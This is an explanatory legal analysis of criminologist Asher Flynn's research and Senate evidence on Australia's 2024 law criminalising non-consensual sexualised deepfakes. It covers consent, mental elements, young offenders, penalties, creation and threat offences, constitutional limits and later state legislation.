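# Asher Flynn's recommendations on criminalising sexualised deepfakes in Australia

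## Flynn's research and the gaps in Australian law before the 2024 Bill

Asher Flynn is an Australian criminologist who studies sexual and gendered violence committed with digital technology. In July 2024 she gave evidence to a Senate committee on the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024 (the Bill). The Bill created a federal offence of sharing sexual material of an adult without their consent. The offence covered sexualised deepfakes, which are images or videos altered or generated with artificial intelligence (AI) to make a real person appear nude or in a sexual act.

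Flynn is a Vice-Chancellor's Distinguished Professor of Criminology at Monash University. She is a chief investigator at the Centre of Excellence for the Elimination of Violence Against Women (CEVAW), a national research centre, where she leads the work on technology-facilitated violence. She mainly studies image-based abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share nude or sexual images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. She has worked on it since 2015, when it was usually called "revenge porn", and the university says her research with Nicola Henry and Anastasia Powell helped shape early laws in the Australian Capital Territory and New South Wales. Her inaugural professorial lecture, which Monash University's *A decade of digital harm* (2026) announced for May 2026, looked back over that work.

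When Flynn gave evidence to the committee, she had already led one of the few surveys of how many people experience this abuse. She had also analysed the criminal law on deepfakes with the legal scholar Jonathan Clough, who gave evidence on the Bill too. Since September 2023 she had been running a study of sexualised deepfakes in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, funded by the Australian Research Council. She has also advised Australia's online safety regulator and sits on a women's safety board at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. These ties are relevant because her recommendations involve both regulators and platforms.

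### The technology and the division of legal powers

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the AI technique behind the first examples, and "fake". According to Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, sexualised deepfakes came to public attention in 2017, when a Reddit user posted material that put the faces of female celebrities onto the bodies of pornography actors. At first, making one took a high-powered computer, a graphics processing unit and time, according to Monash Lens' *Image-based abuse*, an early article on the subject.

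Nudify apps removed most of that effort. The user uploads an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, and the software erases the clothing and fills in a naked body. In the Monash Lens article *Legal loopholes don’t help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*, Flynn, Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott reported that by April 2024 a Google search in Australia for "free deepnude apps" brought up about 712,000 results, and that the apps advertised freely on Instagram and X.

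Australia has nine criminal jurisdictions: the federal one, six states and two territories. The states and territories write most of the criminal law. The federal parliament can legislate only under the powers the Constitution gives it, and the one it can use against online abuse is its power over communications. Federal offences in this area therefore concern the use of a "carriage service", which in practice means a phone or internet service. The Telecommunications Act 1997 defines the term as a service for carrying communications by electromagnetic energy.

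Federal law can cover someone who sends or posts a sexualised deepfake, because they have used a carriage service, but it is harder to apply to someone who makes one and shows it to nobody. The federal Attorney-General's Department told the committee that offences of creation alone were typically a matter for the states and territories, according to *Chapter 2* of the Parliament of Australia's inquiry report. State and territory police can also bring federal charges, so the division is more about who writes an offence than who enforces it.

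The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, runs a civil scheme alongside the criminal law. According to *Chapter 1* of the Parliament of Australia's inquiry report (2024), the Online Safety Act 2021 makes it unlawful to post an intimate image of someone without consent or to threaten to do so. The Commissioner can issue a formal warning, and can order the person who posted the image, the social media service or the hosting provider to remove it. Anyone who posts such an image or refuses a removal notice can face a civil penalty of 500 penalty units. Federal law sets the dollar value of a unit.

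The Commissioner told the committee that informal action had worked in over 80 per cent of cases. The scheme applied to deepfakes as well as real images, but not to making them. The Australian Federal Police Association noted that an offender with little money is effectively immune to civil proceedings, and the Australian Human Rights Commission observed that removal powers operate only after the event.

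### The 2019 survey

How many people does this happen to? The main Australian figures before the Bill came from Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*. In 2019 they surveyed 6,109 people online, about 2,000 each in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The respondents were aged 16 to 64, according to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a later paper on public exposure to deepfakes that also gives the breakdown of the results. Some 14.1 per cent, or 864 people, reported at least one of three experiences:

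| What someone had done with a digitally altered sexual image of the respondent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Created it | 11.3% |
| Distributed it | 10.4% |
| Threatened to distribute it | 10.1% |

The three shares add up to more than twice the total, so many victims had experienced more than one of these. Around 8 per cent of respondents said they had done such things themselves.

The survey asked about any digitally altered nude or sexual image, including crude cut-and-paste jobs as well as AI-made fakes, so the 14 per cent is not a measure of deepfake victims. It may also understate the problem today, because the survey predates current tools. In 2019, few people could have made a convincing fake in seconds on a phone. Respondents could also report only the images they knew about, so a person who didn't know that a classmate had made a fake of them would have answered no.

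Newer surveys that ask specifically about AI have produced lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about perpetration. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.5 per cent of the Australian respondents admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent. The lower figures suggest that the broad definition in the 2019 survey accounts for a good part of its totals, but they do not show that the abuse has declined, because the surveys differ in countries, ages and wording.

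Flynn and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to report being victims, and also more likely to report being perpetrators. Yet the eSafety Commissioner's *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement* of July 2024 put the share of pornographic deepfakes showing women and girls at 99 per cent. The two findings probably measure different things. A count of online videos can include thousands of clips of one famous woman, while a survey counts each person once and includes images that were never shared outside a group chat. The 2022 paper also found higher rates among young people, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, and people who need help with mobility or communication.

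### What the criminal law covered in April 2024

In *Disrupting and Preventing Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Clough and Cooke (2021) examined whether Australian criminal law was keeping pace with the technology. They began with a change in who could be a victim. Much of the older debate concerned former partners who shared real pictures, which requires a relationship with the victim or at least access to an intimate image. AI removed both requirements, so anyone who had ever been photographed was potentially at risk, including from strangers. Flynn and her colleagues recommended a mix of responses instead of relying on criminal law alone.

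A law drafted on the assumption that a private intimate image already existed before someone betrayed a confidence is poorly suited to cases where the abuser starts with a public profile photo. The federal offence then in force was based on something close to that assumption.

Flynn's clearest account of the law before the Bill is the April 2024 Monash Lens article, published about two months before the Bill reached parliament. She and her co-authors wrote that existing image-based abuse laws covered sharing a sexualised deepfake of an adult without consent, or threatening to share one, everywhere in Australia except Tasmania. Only Victoria had a law that specifically covered creating one. In the rest of the country, it was unclear whether creating or possessing one was a crime.

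Speeches by two federal MPs on the Bill are consistent with this account. Payne, in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, also named Tasmania as the one state without a "revenge porn" offence. Thwaites, in *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill*, pointed to Victoria's Justice Legislation Amendment (Sexual Offences and Other Matters) Act 2022, which introduced intimate-image offences that prosecutors could use against people who make or share deepfake pornography.

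State and territory provisions offered coverage on paper but were not uniform. The Human Rights Commission described them to the committee as "a patchwork of protections". The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, put the maximum penalties for sharing at around three years in prison.

Some other countries' national laws also left creation out. According to the same Monash Lens article, as of April 2024 the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 criminalised sharing and threats to share but not creation. The United States had no national law on either creation or distribution, though at least three states (Hawaii, Louisiana and Texas) had extended their laws to creation.

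Flynn and her co-authors concluded that Australian law needed further change on creating, producing and possessing sexualised deepfakes, partly because they expected a creation offence to make nudify apps harder to advertise. They wanted any new offence to come with measures outside the criminal law. They considered sharing largely covered already, but the federal government's Bill addressed sharing because federal prosecutors had come to doubt that the main offence available to them worked against deepfakes.

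### The problem with "private sexual material"

Until September 2024, the federal Criminal Code dealt with sexual images of adults through a basic offence and two more serious versions of it. The basic offence, in section 474.17(1), was using a carriage service to menace, harass or cause offence, with a maximum of three years in prison. If the offender did this by transmitting "private sexual material", section 474.17A raised the maximum to six years, or to seven if the offender already had three civil penalty orders under the Online Safety Act.

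The difficulty was that material counted as private sexual material only if a reasonable person would say that the circumstances it showed carried an expectation of privacy. This test makes sense for a nude photograph sent to a partner, but it is much less clear what was private in many deepfakes.

The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the federal prosecution service, illustrated this for the committee with the example of someone putting a picture of a victim's face onto a pornographic video that is already public. People show their faces in public, and anyone can watch the original video. In the prosecutors' view, neither part carried an expectation of privacy, so the finished fake was generally not private sexual material.

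They also gave the reverse case. If the offender starts with a sexual image that the victim shared in confidence, or that someone took without the victim's knowledge, and edits other sexual activity into it, the result does qualify. The source image was private, even though the activity in the fake never happened. On this reading, two fakes could look equally real and do equal harm, but one would expose its sender to six years in prison and the other to three, depending on the source image. This gave less protection to people who had never made an intimate image, the group that nudify apps and face-swapping had newly put at risk.

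Existing law still covered some such cases. iTnews' *Commonwealth DPP taking briefs on deepfakes from police* reported that, in a submission to a separate inquiry into cybercrime, the prosecutors said police had already referred deepfake cases to them. The most likely charge was the basic offence, and they pointed out that its maximum penalty was three years. They also had to show that the conduct was menacing, harassing or offensive, as lack of consent was not enough for that charge.

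In *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*, Scarr supported the Bill's aim but questioned whether the old law had this gap. Scarr, the committee's deputy chair and a member of the opposition Coalition, asked why a person would not expect privacy when it came to having their face attached to pornography. He also noted that the prosecutors had cited no court decision for their view. When the previous government introduced the definition in 2018, it explained in the explanatory memorandum that the words "appears to depict" were meant for doctored images, and gave the example of a face from an innocuous photograph placed on another person's body in a sexual pose. That example is nearly the same as the prosecutors' own case, and Scarr asked what the words were for if the old offence did not cover it.

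On the prosecutors' reading, the words still had some effect, since they covered a private image that someone had later altered. But that reading does not account for the memorandum's example, which begins with an ordinary photograph. An expectation-of-privacy test also did not always exclude deepfakes. The Online Safety Act had such a test, and the eSafety Commissioner still took the view that her scheme covered synthetic images. Scarr's account of what parliament intended in 2018 looks right. The prosecutors' practical concern was that a court would treat the privacy requirement as a separate test, and the Law Council agreed that the more serious offences might not apply to deepfakes.

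Scarr suggested amending the existing offence to remove the doubt. Parliament's amending Act instead repealed the definition (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) and replaced the offences that relied on it. The new law took effect on 3 September 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department, and focuses on whether the person in the image consented to the sharing.

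## The 2024 Bill and Flynn's Senate evidence on consent, intent and young offenders

Mark Dreyfus, then the federal Attorney-General, introduced the Bill on 5 June 2024. In his second reading speech, he told the House of Representatives that the new offences followed a "consent" model, which he said would cover artificial and real sexual material better than the old offences had. The government had promised the legislation in May, after a meeting of National Cabinet (the prime minister and the state and territory leaders) on gender-based violence.

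The Senate sent the Bill to its Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee on 27 June, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to the committee's report. Submissions closed on 19 July. The committee held its only public hearing in Canberra on 23 July and reported on 8 August. Dreyfus (2024) announced in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* that parliament had passed the Bill on 21 August. Royal assent followed on 2 September, and the Act commenced the next day.

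Flynn appeared at the hearing in a private capacity, not on behalf of Monash. The committee's report cites only her oral evidence. The Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page lists seven sets of witnesses' written answers to follow-up questions, none from her.

### The elements of the offences

The underlying offence is in section 474.17A of the Criminal Code, as rewritten by the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024). It has four elements:

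1. The accused used a carriage service to transmit material of another person. "Transmit" includes making available, publishing, distributing, advertising and promoting.
2. The other person is, or appears to be, 18 or older.
3. The material depicts, or appears to depict, that person in a sexual pose or sexual activity, or shows their sexual organs or anal region or, if the person is female, her breasts.
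4. The accused knew that the person did not consent to the transmission, or was reckless about whether they consented.

The maximum penalty is six years in prison. Prosecutors should rarely have trouble proving that the accused used a carriage service, because under an existing rule in the Code a court presumes this once they have proved the conduct itself. Material showing someone who is, or appears to be, under 18 falls under the separate offences for child abuse material.

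The offence applies whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered using technology. A note to the section gives deepfakes as an example and describes them as "realistic but false", but the offence itself does not include the word "realistic". Clough thought it should, because giving real and fake images the same maximum penalty assumes that the fakes are lifelike enough to do similar harm. Schmidt reported in *Australian schools grappling with AI-driven deepfake crisis* that Clough told the hearing cartoons and avatars might be "terribly degrading and repugnant" but would fall outside the provision. Ransley reported in *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor’s deepfake image-based abuse laws to go further* that Angela Lynch of the Queensland Sexual Assault Network wanted the law to cover animations and avatars that resemble a person. The Australian Federal Police preferred the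 broad wording because it would not become outdated as the technology changed. Under that wording, courts will have to decide how lifelike an image must be before it "appears to depict" someone.

Two aggravated offences carry up to seven years in prison. One applies when the sender was also responsible for creating or altering the material. The other applies when the sender already had at least three civil penalty orders under the Online Safety Act, for posting or threatening to post intimate images or for ignoring certain removal notices. Prosecutors have to prove the underlying offence in both cases, and the court can still convict on that offence if they fail to prove the aggravating circumstance.

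Suppose a man copies a photograph of a 30-year-old colleague from her public profile, runs it through a nudify app and sends the result to six friends in a group chat. He has used a carriage service to send a picture of an adult that appears to show her breasts, even though the body is not hers. He commits the underlying offence if he knew she would not agree or if he never considered her consent, because recklessness in this section includes "not giving any thought" to the question. Because he made the picture himself, he also faces the aggravated offence, which has a seven-year maximum.

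A friend who forwards the picture to another chat commits the underlying offence, but one who only looks at it does not. The Act would also not have applied if the man had kept the picture on his phone, a gap that was the most common complaint about the Bill. It covers anything a person transmits after commencement, so it would apply even if he had made the picture years earlier. On the federal prosecutors' reading of the old law, he would probably have faced only the basic offence, which had a lower maximum penalty, because he started from a public photograph of a clothed woman.

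### The exceptions and the breadth of the offence

The Act has four exceptions, none of which protects someone who shares sexual material made with a nudify app. Three are fairly specific and cover law enforcement, court or tribunal proceedings, and genuine medical or scientific purposes. The fourth applies if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable. To decide that, a court looks at the content of the material, the circumstances, the age and vulnerability of the person depicted, the effect on their privacy, and their relationship with the sender.

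It may help many other people, because the four elements on their own are very broad. Someone who forwards a news photograph of a topless protester, without thinking about whether she agreed to it being shared, appears to satisfy all four, and only the reasonable-person exception keeps them from committing an offence. The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks draft laws for their effect on rights, had a similar concern about non-sexual nudity. It also noted that the Bill did not define "sexual pose", and asked whether the government had considered keeping the old offence and adding a new one for deepfakes alone.

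The Law Council argued that an offence this wide would leave too much to the discretion of police and prosecutors. It and Clough both wanted acceptability to be an element of the offence, as it is in Victoria, rather than an exception. Prosecutors must prove an element in every case, whereas an exception places an evidential burden on the accused, who must point to some evidence that the transmission was acceptable before prosecutors have to disprove it. The Attorney-General's Department replied that the exceptions kept the offences proportionate and in line with community standards. The choice probably matters little for sexualised deepfakes, because a reasonable person would find few of them acceptable to share. It matters more for real images, where harmless sharing is much easier to imagine.

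### What counts as consent

The offence depends on consent, but neither the Bill nor the Act defines it. In evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues* chapter of the committee's report, Flynn understood the Bill to treat consent as free and voluntary agreement. She called it "a useful element of this legislation" that a person who gives consent no thought still commits an offence. She said people should think about whether they have consent before they act. But she wanted "a clear definition of what consent is and what it isn't", so that offenders could not argue that the law did not cover some aspect of it.

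Clough had a more basic objection to the provision. As he read it, prosecutors had to prove that the accused knew of or was reckless about the lack of consent, but did not separately have to prove that the other person had not consented. He allowed that he might have missed something. The enacted text supports his reading, since the absence of consent appears only as something the accused knew or was reckless about. Oddly, someone who shared a picture without thinking about consent could therefore be guilty even if the person in it had consented. Clough thought the absence of consent should be a separate element of such a serious crime. He noted that Victoria instead treats consent as a defence, which he described as another way of making the point explicit.

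He also favoured spelling out, as Victoria does, that consent must be positively communicated. Otherwise, he warned, people would say "I just assumed everyone was sharing it, therefore I could share it". Lynch also argued for affirmative consent, saying it would help the law deal with coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship. Nicole Lambert, of the National Association of Services Against Sexual Violence, said that defence lawyers could exploit an unclear concept.

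The Attorney-General's Department answered that the ordinary meaning of consent was enough. It understood consent as a free or voluntary decision, which excludes agreement obtained through fear, force or deception. The department said that the Bill was a targeted reform and that a special definition could have made the Criminal Code inconsistent while the Law Reform Commission was examining consent more broadly.

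That answer deals with coercion, but not with the mistaken assumption of consent that worried Clough. The rule Flynn praised covers someone who never considers consent. Someone who considers it and decides that it is probably fine falls under the Code's general test of recklessness, so prosecutors must show that he was aware of a substantial risk that the person did not consent, and that taking the risk was unjustifiable. Requiring positive communication of consent would make it much harder for him to argue that he assumed it. This would make the most difference with real images, where the victim may have sent the picture willingly or posted similar ones. It would matter less for deepfakes, because a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague will already struggle to persuade anyone that he assumed she had agreed.

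### Motives and the mental element

Flynn told the committee that perpetrators' motives vary considerably. Some want to humiliate or harm the victim, often around the end of a relationship. Some use an image, or the threat of making one, to stop a partner from leaving or to extract sexual activity or something else. Others are "just having a bit of a laugh". Schmidt reported that her examples ranged from something made at a bucks party (stag night) to deliberate sextortion (blackmail using sexual images).

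This range matters for how the law defines a guilty state of mind. If the offence had required an intention to cause harm or distress, a man who sent a fake nude to his friends for laughs could say he meant no harm, and that might be true, particularly if he never expected the victim to find out. The committee does not quote Flynn as drawing this conclusion, but it follows from her evidence. The Act avoids the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge or recklessness about consent, and the sender's reasons are irrelevant to guilt.

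Queensland police told the committee that their state's offence applies when someone shares an intimate image without consent in a way that would cause the other person distress. Because that test depends on the effect on the victim, someone who shares an image as a joke can still be guilty, but prosecutors must also prove that the sharing would cause distress. The 2024 Act has no such requirement, and it dropped the old federal test of menacing, harassing or offensive conduct.

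The Act could also cover the bucks party example. If a guest pastes the groom's face onto a naked body and sends the picture to the group, every element of the offence may be present, and the aggravated offence applies because the guest made the picture. His best argument would be the reasonable-person exception, which the court would decide after he raised it. The relevant circumstances would include his relationship to the groom and the size of the group. A court might well accept the exception for a mild joke between close friends, but would be far less likely to accept it for a picture of a woman the guests knew from work.

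### Whether six and seven years are too much

Because motive is irrelevant to guilt, someone who sends a deepfake thoughtlessly can face the same maximum sentence as a blackmailer. The Law Council objected to this on behalf of the accused, calling recklessness "an insufficient mental element to ground liability" for offences that carry six or seven years. It also objected to the gap between federal and state penalties. State and territory maximums are around three years, so two people who did the same thing could face very different sentences depending on which law the police chose.

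The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, the national sex workers' association, also called the penalties excessive. They warned that a seven-year maximum might make people eligible for supervision or detention after they had served their sentences. But the Human Rights Commission thought the penalties reflected the seriousness of the offences and the severe harm they could do, and expected them to deter offending. The department argued that a higher maximum was justified for people with three civil penalty orders because they had continued to disregard the harm to victims. The committee found the penalties proportionate.

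The government carried the six-year maximum over from the old offence involving private sexual material. But without the old test of menacing, harassing or offensive conduct, the same maximum now applies to a wider range of conduct, so the Law Council's complaint has some merit. Its objection to recklessness as such is weaker, because many serious sexual offences already rest on recklessness about consent and a maximum is meant for the worst cases. The objection is strongest for people who gave no thought to consent, but Flynn singled out the Bill's coverage of these people as useful. Her reason was that an offence that excused thoughtlessness would give people little reason to ask for consent.

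The Law Council did not oppose the Bill as a whole. In the summary of its submission, it accepted the need for clear federal offences and presented its objections as matters of proportionality. The submission arrived on 30 July, a week after the hearing, so senators had no chance to question the Law Council about it. Scarr thought the submission's points had warranted more consideration, and blamed the short timetable.

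### Children as offenders

The Act protects only adults, but it can apply to offenders as young as 10, the age of criminal responsibility for federal offences. A 14-year-old who sends classmates a sexualised deepfake of a teacher could therefore face the same charge as an adult. Independent Schools Australia, which represents non-government schools, told the committee of several recent cases of students making or sharing deepfakes of other students and of staff.

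Because the penalties were up to six or seven years, Flynn said prosecuting a child should require the approval, or at least the expertise, of the Director of Public Prosecutions. She also pointed out that when children target other children, the material is child exploitation material, which needs different treatment from imagery of adults. For young people generally, she wanted more emphasis on education and prevention.

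The age threshold Flynn proposed is unclear. The committee quotes her as saying that "from 16 and above, you should be getting approval", and that she thought this was working well in Victoria. But according to Sexual Assault Services Victoria, prosecutors there need the Director's consent to proceed against a person under 16. Taken literally, Flynn's words would protect 16- and 17-year-olds but not younger children, who have the stronger claim to protection. Since she cited Victoria favourably, she most likely meant its under-16 rule, and either she misspoke or the uncorrected proof transcript the committee quoted is wrong. She may instead have wanted to extend the check to older teenagers.

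The Law Council made the same recommendation unambiguously. It wanted any prosecution of a child under 16 to require the federal Director's consent, in line with Victoria and New South Wales, and it wanted police to be able to issue cautions instead of laying charges. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who also made a submission, suggested adding the offender's age to the factors in the reasonable-person exception. Under her proposal, age would have affected whether the child had committed an offence, and not only whether to prosecute.

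Police and prosecutors thought their existing discretion was enough. Ian McCartney, a deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, said the force had never charged anyone under 18 under the existing legislation. The Commonwealth Director's office said only an Assistant Director or someone more senior could decide to prosecute a juvenile. The law has also long presumed that children between 10 and 14 cannot commit crimes, and prosecutors must rebut this presumption by proving that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong.

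Together these safeguards make it unlikely that a thoughtless 12-year-old would end up in prison, but they are not quite what Flynn asked for. Prosecutors can change an internal policy without going to parliament, and McCartney's record concerned the old offences, which covered fewer deepfakes. State police can also lay the federal charge, so restraint by the federal force limits only some charges. Parliament did not add a requirement for the Director's approval, and the Act has no special rule for young offenders.

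### The committee's recommendations and the two-year review

The committee made four recommendations. Recommendation 1 was the only one about the wording of the offences. The committee recommended that the Attorney-General review the threshold of three civil penalty orders for the aggravated offence after two years of operation, instead of recommending an amendment. Two others dealt with state and territory laws and with education in schools. Recommendation 4 was that the Senate pass the Bill urgently, subject to the other three, and parliament passed it 13 days later.

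Several witnesses thought this threshold was unworkable. The Human Rights Commission and Sexual Assault Services Victoria wanted to reduce it to one order. Noelle Martin, a survivor of image-based abuse who campaigns for law reform, noted that the eSafety Commissioner had sought few such orders, so hardly anyone could reach three. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, largely agreed about the numbers. As far as she knew, her office had never dealt with anyone who offended more than three times, and she was unsure how often prosecutors would use the offence. Queensland police said that civil penalty orders do not appear on an interstate criminal history check, so officers might not know that a suspect had any.

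The department defended the three-order threshold by saying that it came from the old law and identified people who had persisted after repeated formal action. That explains why repeat offenders might deserve a higher maximum penalty, but not why it should take three orders to identify them. The aggravated offence for people who created or altered the material is likely to matter far more in practice, because many people who share sexualised deepfakes will also have made them.

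Scarr recommended amending the Bill to require a broader, independent review after two years, which could also examine the definition of consent, the medical exception and consistency with state laws. Parliament did not add this requirement, so the Attorney-General has no statutory duty to carry out a review. The Attorney-General's Department later published the government's response to the committee's recommendations and to Scarr's, and on 12 September 2024 it issued a fact sheet to guide police on the new offences. The two years ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether a review has taken place.

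## Creation, possession and threats: what the Act left out and what the states have done since

The Act punishes someone for making a sexualised deepfake only if they also transmit it, and it has no separate offence of threatening to make or share one. Submissions to the committee repeatedly raised both gaps, and several states have since legislated on one or both.

### Threats

Flynn told the committee that perpetrators quite commonly threaten to create or distribute an image, whether or not it exists. If there is no image, the underlying offence cannot apply, because there is nothing to transmit. AI has also made these threats more believable. A woman who had never posed for a nude photograph could once have dismissed such a threat as a bluff, but now an abuser needs only an ordinary picture of her to make a fake one.

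Michael Bradley, a lawyer who gave evidence in a private capacity, said that threats to share images were common in coercive control and were "an act of abuse" in themselves. The eSafety Commissioner noted that the Bill would not cover sexual extortion, the form of image-based abuse that people most often reported to her office, unless the offender shared the material.

Christina Choi, of the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions' office, replied that prosecutors could charge some threats under the existing offence of using a carriage service to menace or harass. According to the Parliament of Australia's committee report, that offence covers a threat sent by phone or email but not one made face to face. Her answer deals with most online sextortion but is much less useful when a partner makes the threat in person, which is the kind of case Bradley had in mind.

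Every state and territory except Tasmania already had laws covering threats to distribute a sexualised deepfake. In-person threats in Tasmania were still not covered, and threats to make an image might not be covered anywhere, because the laws were written about distribution.

### The case for a creation offence

Rachael Burgin, head of Rape and Sexual Assault Research and Advocacy, told the committee that "harm is enacted at the point of creation". The Australian Human Rights Commission also wanted a standalone offence, including for images made solely for personal use. It argued that making the image is itself a violation, and that a law against it would give educators something to build on. Rebecca Delfino considered those who create this material at least as culpable as those who transmit it.

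Clare McGlynn, a British law professor, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak made the most developed argument for criminalising creation. They called creating sexualised deepfakes the "new voyeurism". Many legal systems punish a man who secretly films someone undressing, even if the victim never finds out and he never meant to show anyone. McGlynn and Toparlak reasoned that the victim's ignorance should not excuse the maker of a deepfake either. They added that leaving creation out of the law would signal that society tolerates it.

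The comparison with voyeurism is a good answer to the claim that an image nobody else sees cannot wrong anyone, but it doesn't fully explain what the wrong is. A voyeur sees the victim's real body, whereas someone using a nudify app learns nothing true about her. To treat the two alike, one has to hold that using a person's likeness for sex without her consent is wrong in itself. A more practical argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that once the file exists, its maker can share it in a moment and someone else can find or steal it.

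In her April 2024 Monash Lens article, Flynn argued, among other things, that a creation offence would make nudify apps harder to advertise. Some evidence to the committee supports this. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, who used to work in the technology industry, said many US companies "will not act unless it is strictly illegal". McGlynn and Toparlak also thought a creation offence might push technology companies to develop better countermeasures.

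But there are reasons to expect a small effect. Victoria had already legislated against creation in 2022, and Flynn and her co-authors still found the apps advertising freely on Instagram and X in 2024. This is weak evidence, since a platform that sells advertising nationally may not change its rules for one state. Stronger evidence is that the companies often had rules already. Google told the committee that its app store prohibited apps containing non-consensual sexual deepfakes, while Inman Grant said that app stores did not enforce their policies consistently. When Apple's representatives visited her office, her staff found pornography apps on its store in front of them.

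A creation offence also applies to the person who uses the app. To convict its operator or advertiser, prosecutors would have to rely on general rules about helping or encouraging a crime, often against a company overseas. The offence would strengthen the case of regulators and journalists who ask a platform to drop an advertisement, but it would probably not remove many advertisements without regulation of the apps themselves. A better test would compare advertising before and after February 2026, when New South Wales, the most populous state, began criminalising creation.

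### The case against

In its discussion of a creation offence, the committee quotes nobody who opposed one in principle. The main objections come from elsewhere, including one based on private fantasy that Carl Öhman, a researcher in digital ethics, set out in a 2020 paper on what he called the "pervert's dilemma". Most people accept that sexual fantasies about a real person are nobody else's business, so it is not obvious why a picture that stays equally private should be different. Öhman answered that judging each picture in isolation misses the wider practice, which overwhelmingly targets women and helps to keep them unequal.

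The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was more sceptical of criminalising the making of an image without sharing it. Its 2022 report on intimate image abuse recommended several new offences, but not that one. The Commission doubted that the harm was serious enough to justify a crime and expected such a law to be difficult to enforce.

A creation offence would be hard to enforce because police will rarely know about an image that has never left someone's phone, unless they find it while investigating something else or a partner comes across it. Flynn's later interviews suggest that enforcement was weak in general. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* says that none of the perpetrators she interviewed had faced legal consequences, and that victims had little or no recourse even when they went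 to the police. Voyeurism is also hard to detect, but few people think that is a reason to legalise it. A creation offence might be most useful when police already have the device and can show who made the image, but cannot prove that the person sent it to anyone.

Free expression was a minor concern in the inquiry. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance warned that tighter regulation of platforms must not lead to sex workers losing their accounts. They also criticised the Bill as reactive and built around punishment, a criticism that would apply at least as strongly to a further offence. The expression argument seems weak for a realistic fake nude of an identifiable person, because satirists and artists rarely need one to make their point. It is stronger against laws that extend beyond sexual images, as South Australia's does.

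### The constitutional obstacle

The Attorney-General's Department cited the limits of federal power as the reason the Act left out creation, and the federal government did not argue that creation was harmless. The department added that the states and territories typically dealt with "pure creation" even of child sexual abuse material. Its argument rests partly on custom, and several witnesses thought the federal parliament could go further.

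Bradley argued that the existing power over communications should be enough, because making AI content would require a carriage service. Vinny Vijay, a criminal lawyer, agreed. This is right for a nudify app that runs on a website, because the user has to upload a photograph and download the result. It is less convincing for someone who runs a model on his own computer, where the only link to a carriage service may be that he once downloaded the software. Bradley also pointed to terrorism offences, which punish people for accessing or creating material well before they distribute it. But those offences depend on the person's purpose, and he accepted that a similar federal offence would also require intent. A man who never intends to share his images might therefore still escape it.

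Delfino proposed adding "create" to the Bill's definition of "transmit". This would have needed very little drafting and kept the link to a carriage service. It would also have exposed someone who made a single private image to a maximum sentence of six years, twice what any Australian state has since chosen.

One of two other routes Clough suggested was an offence of accessing the material, modelled on the law on child exploitation material. This would fit federal power well, since people usually access the material over the internet, and it would cover viewers as well as makers. It might not cover an image that someone made and kept offline.

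His other suggestion was the external affairs power, which lets the federal parliament pass laws to carry out Australia's international obligations. An offence based on it would not have to involve a carriage service. The government would have to identify a suitable obligation and show that the offence was a reasonable way of meeting it. The right to privacy in article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is one candidate, because the Human Rights Commission had told the committee that sexualised deepfakes interfere with that right.

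Angela Lynch's organisation, the Queensland Sexual Assault Network, raised the possibility of the states handing power to the Commonwealth, while Sexual Assault Services Victoria wanted all jurisdictions to legislate consistently. The committee chose consistent legislation. Recommendation 2 asked the Attorney-General to continue working with state and territory counterparts, through the Standing Council of Attorneys-General, on harmonised offences for creating sexual material without consent, and for threats to create or distribute it that do not involve a carriage service. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*, the government accepted the recommendation but promised only to continue that work, and gave neither a model law nor a deadline.

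### What the states have done

Victoria already had an offence of producing an intimate image, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison, and South Australia and New South Wales added creation offences in 2025. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, lists these three in its summary as the states that had gone further than the federal law by late August 2026.

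| Jurisdiction | Is it a crime to make a sexualised deepfake of an adult without sharing it? | Maximum for making | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | No | None | Only under the general offence of menacing or harassing by carriage service |
| Victoria | Yes | 3 years | To share |
| New South Wales | Yes, from 16 February 2026 | 3 years | To share, create or alter |
| South Australia | Yes, from 3 November 2025, if wholly generated | 2 years | To share |
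| Queensland | Proposed in April 2026 | 3 years (proposed) | To share |
| Western Australia, ACT, Northern Territory | No specific offence in Bailie's summary | None | To share |
| Tasmania | No specific offence in Bailie's summary | None | No state offence as of April 2024 |

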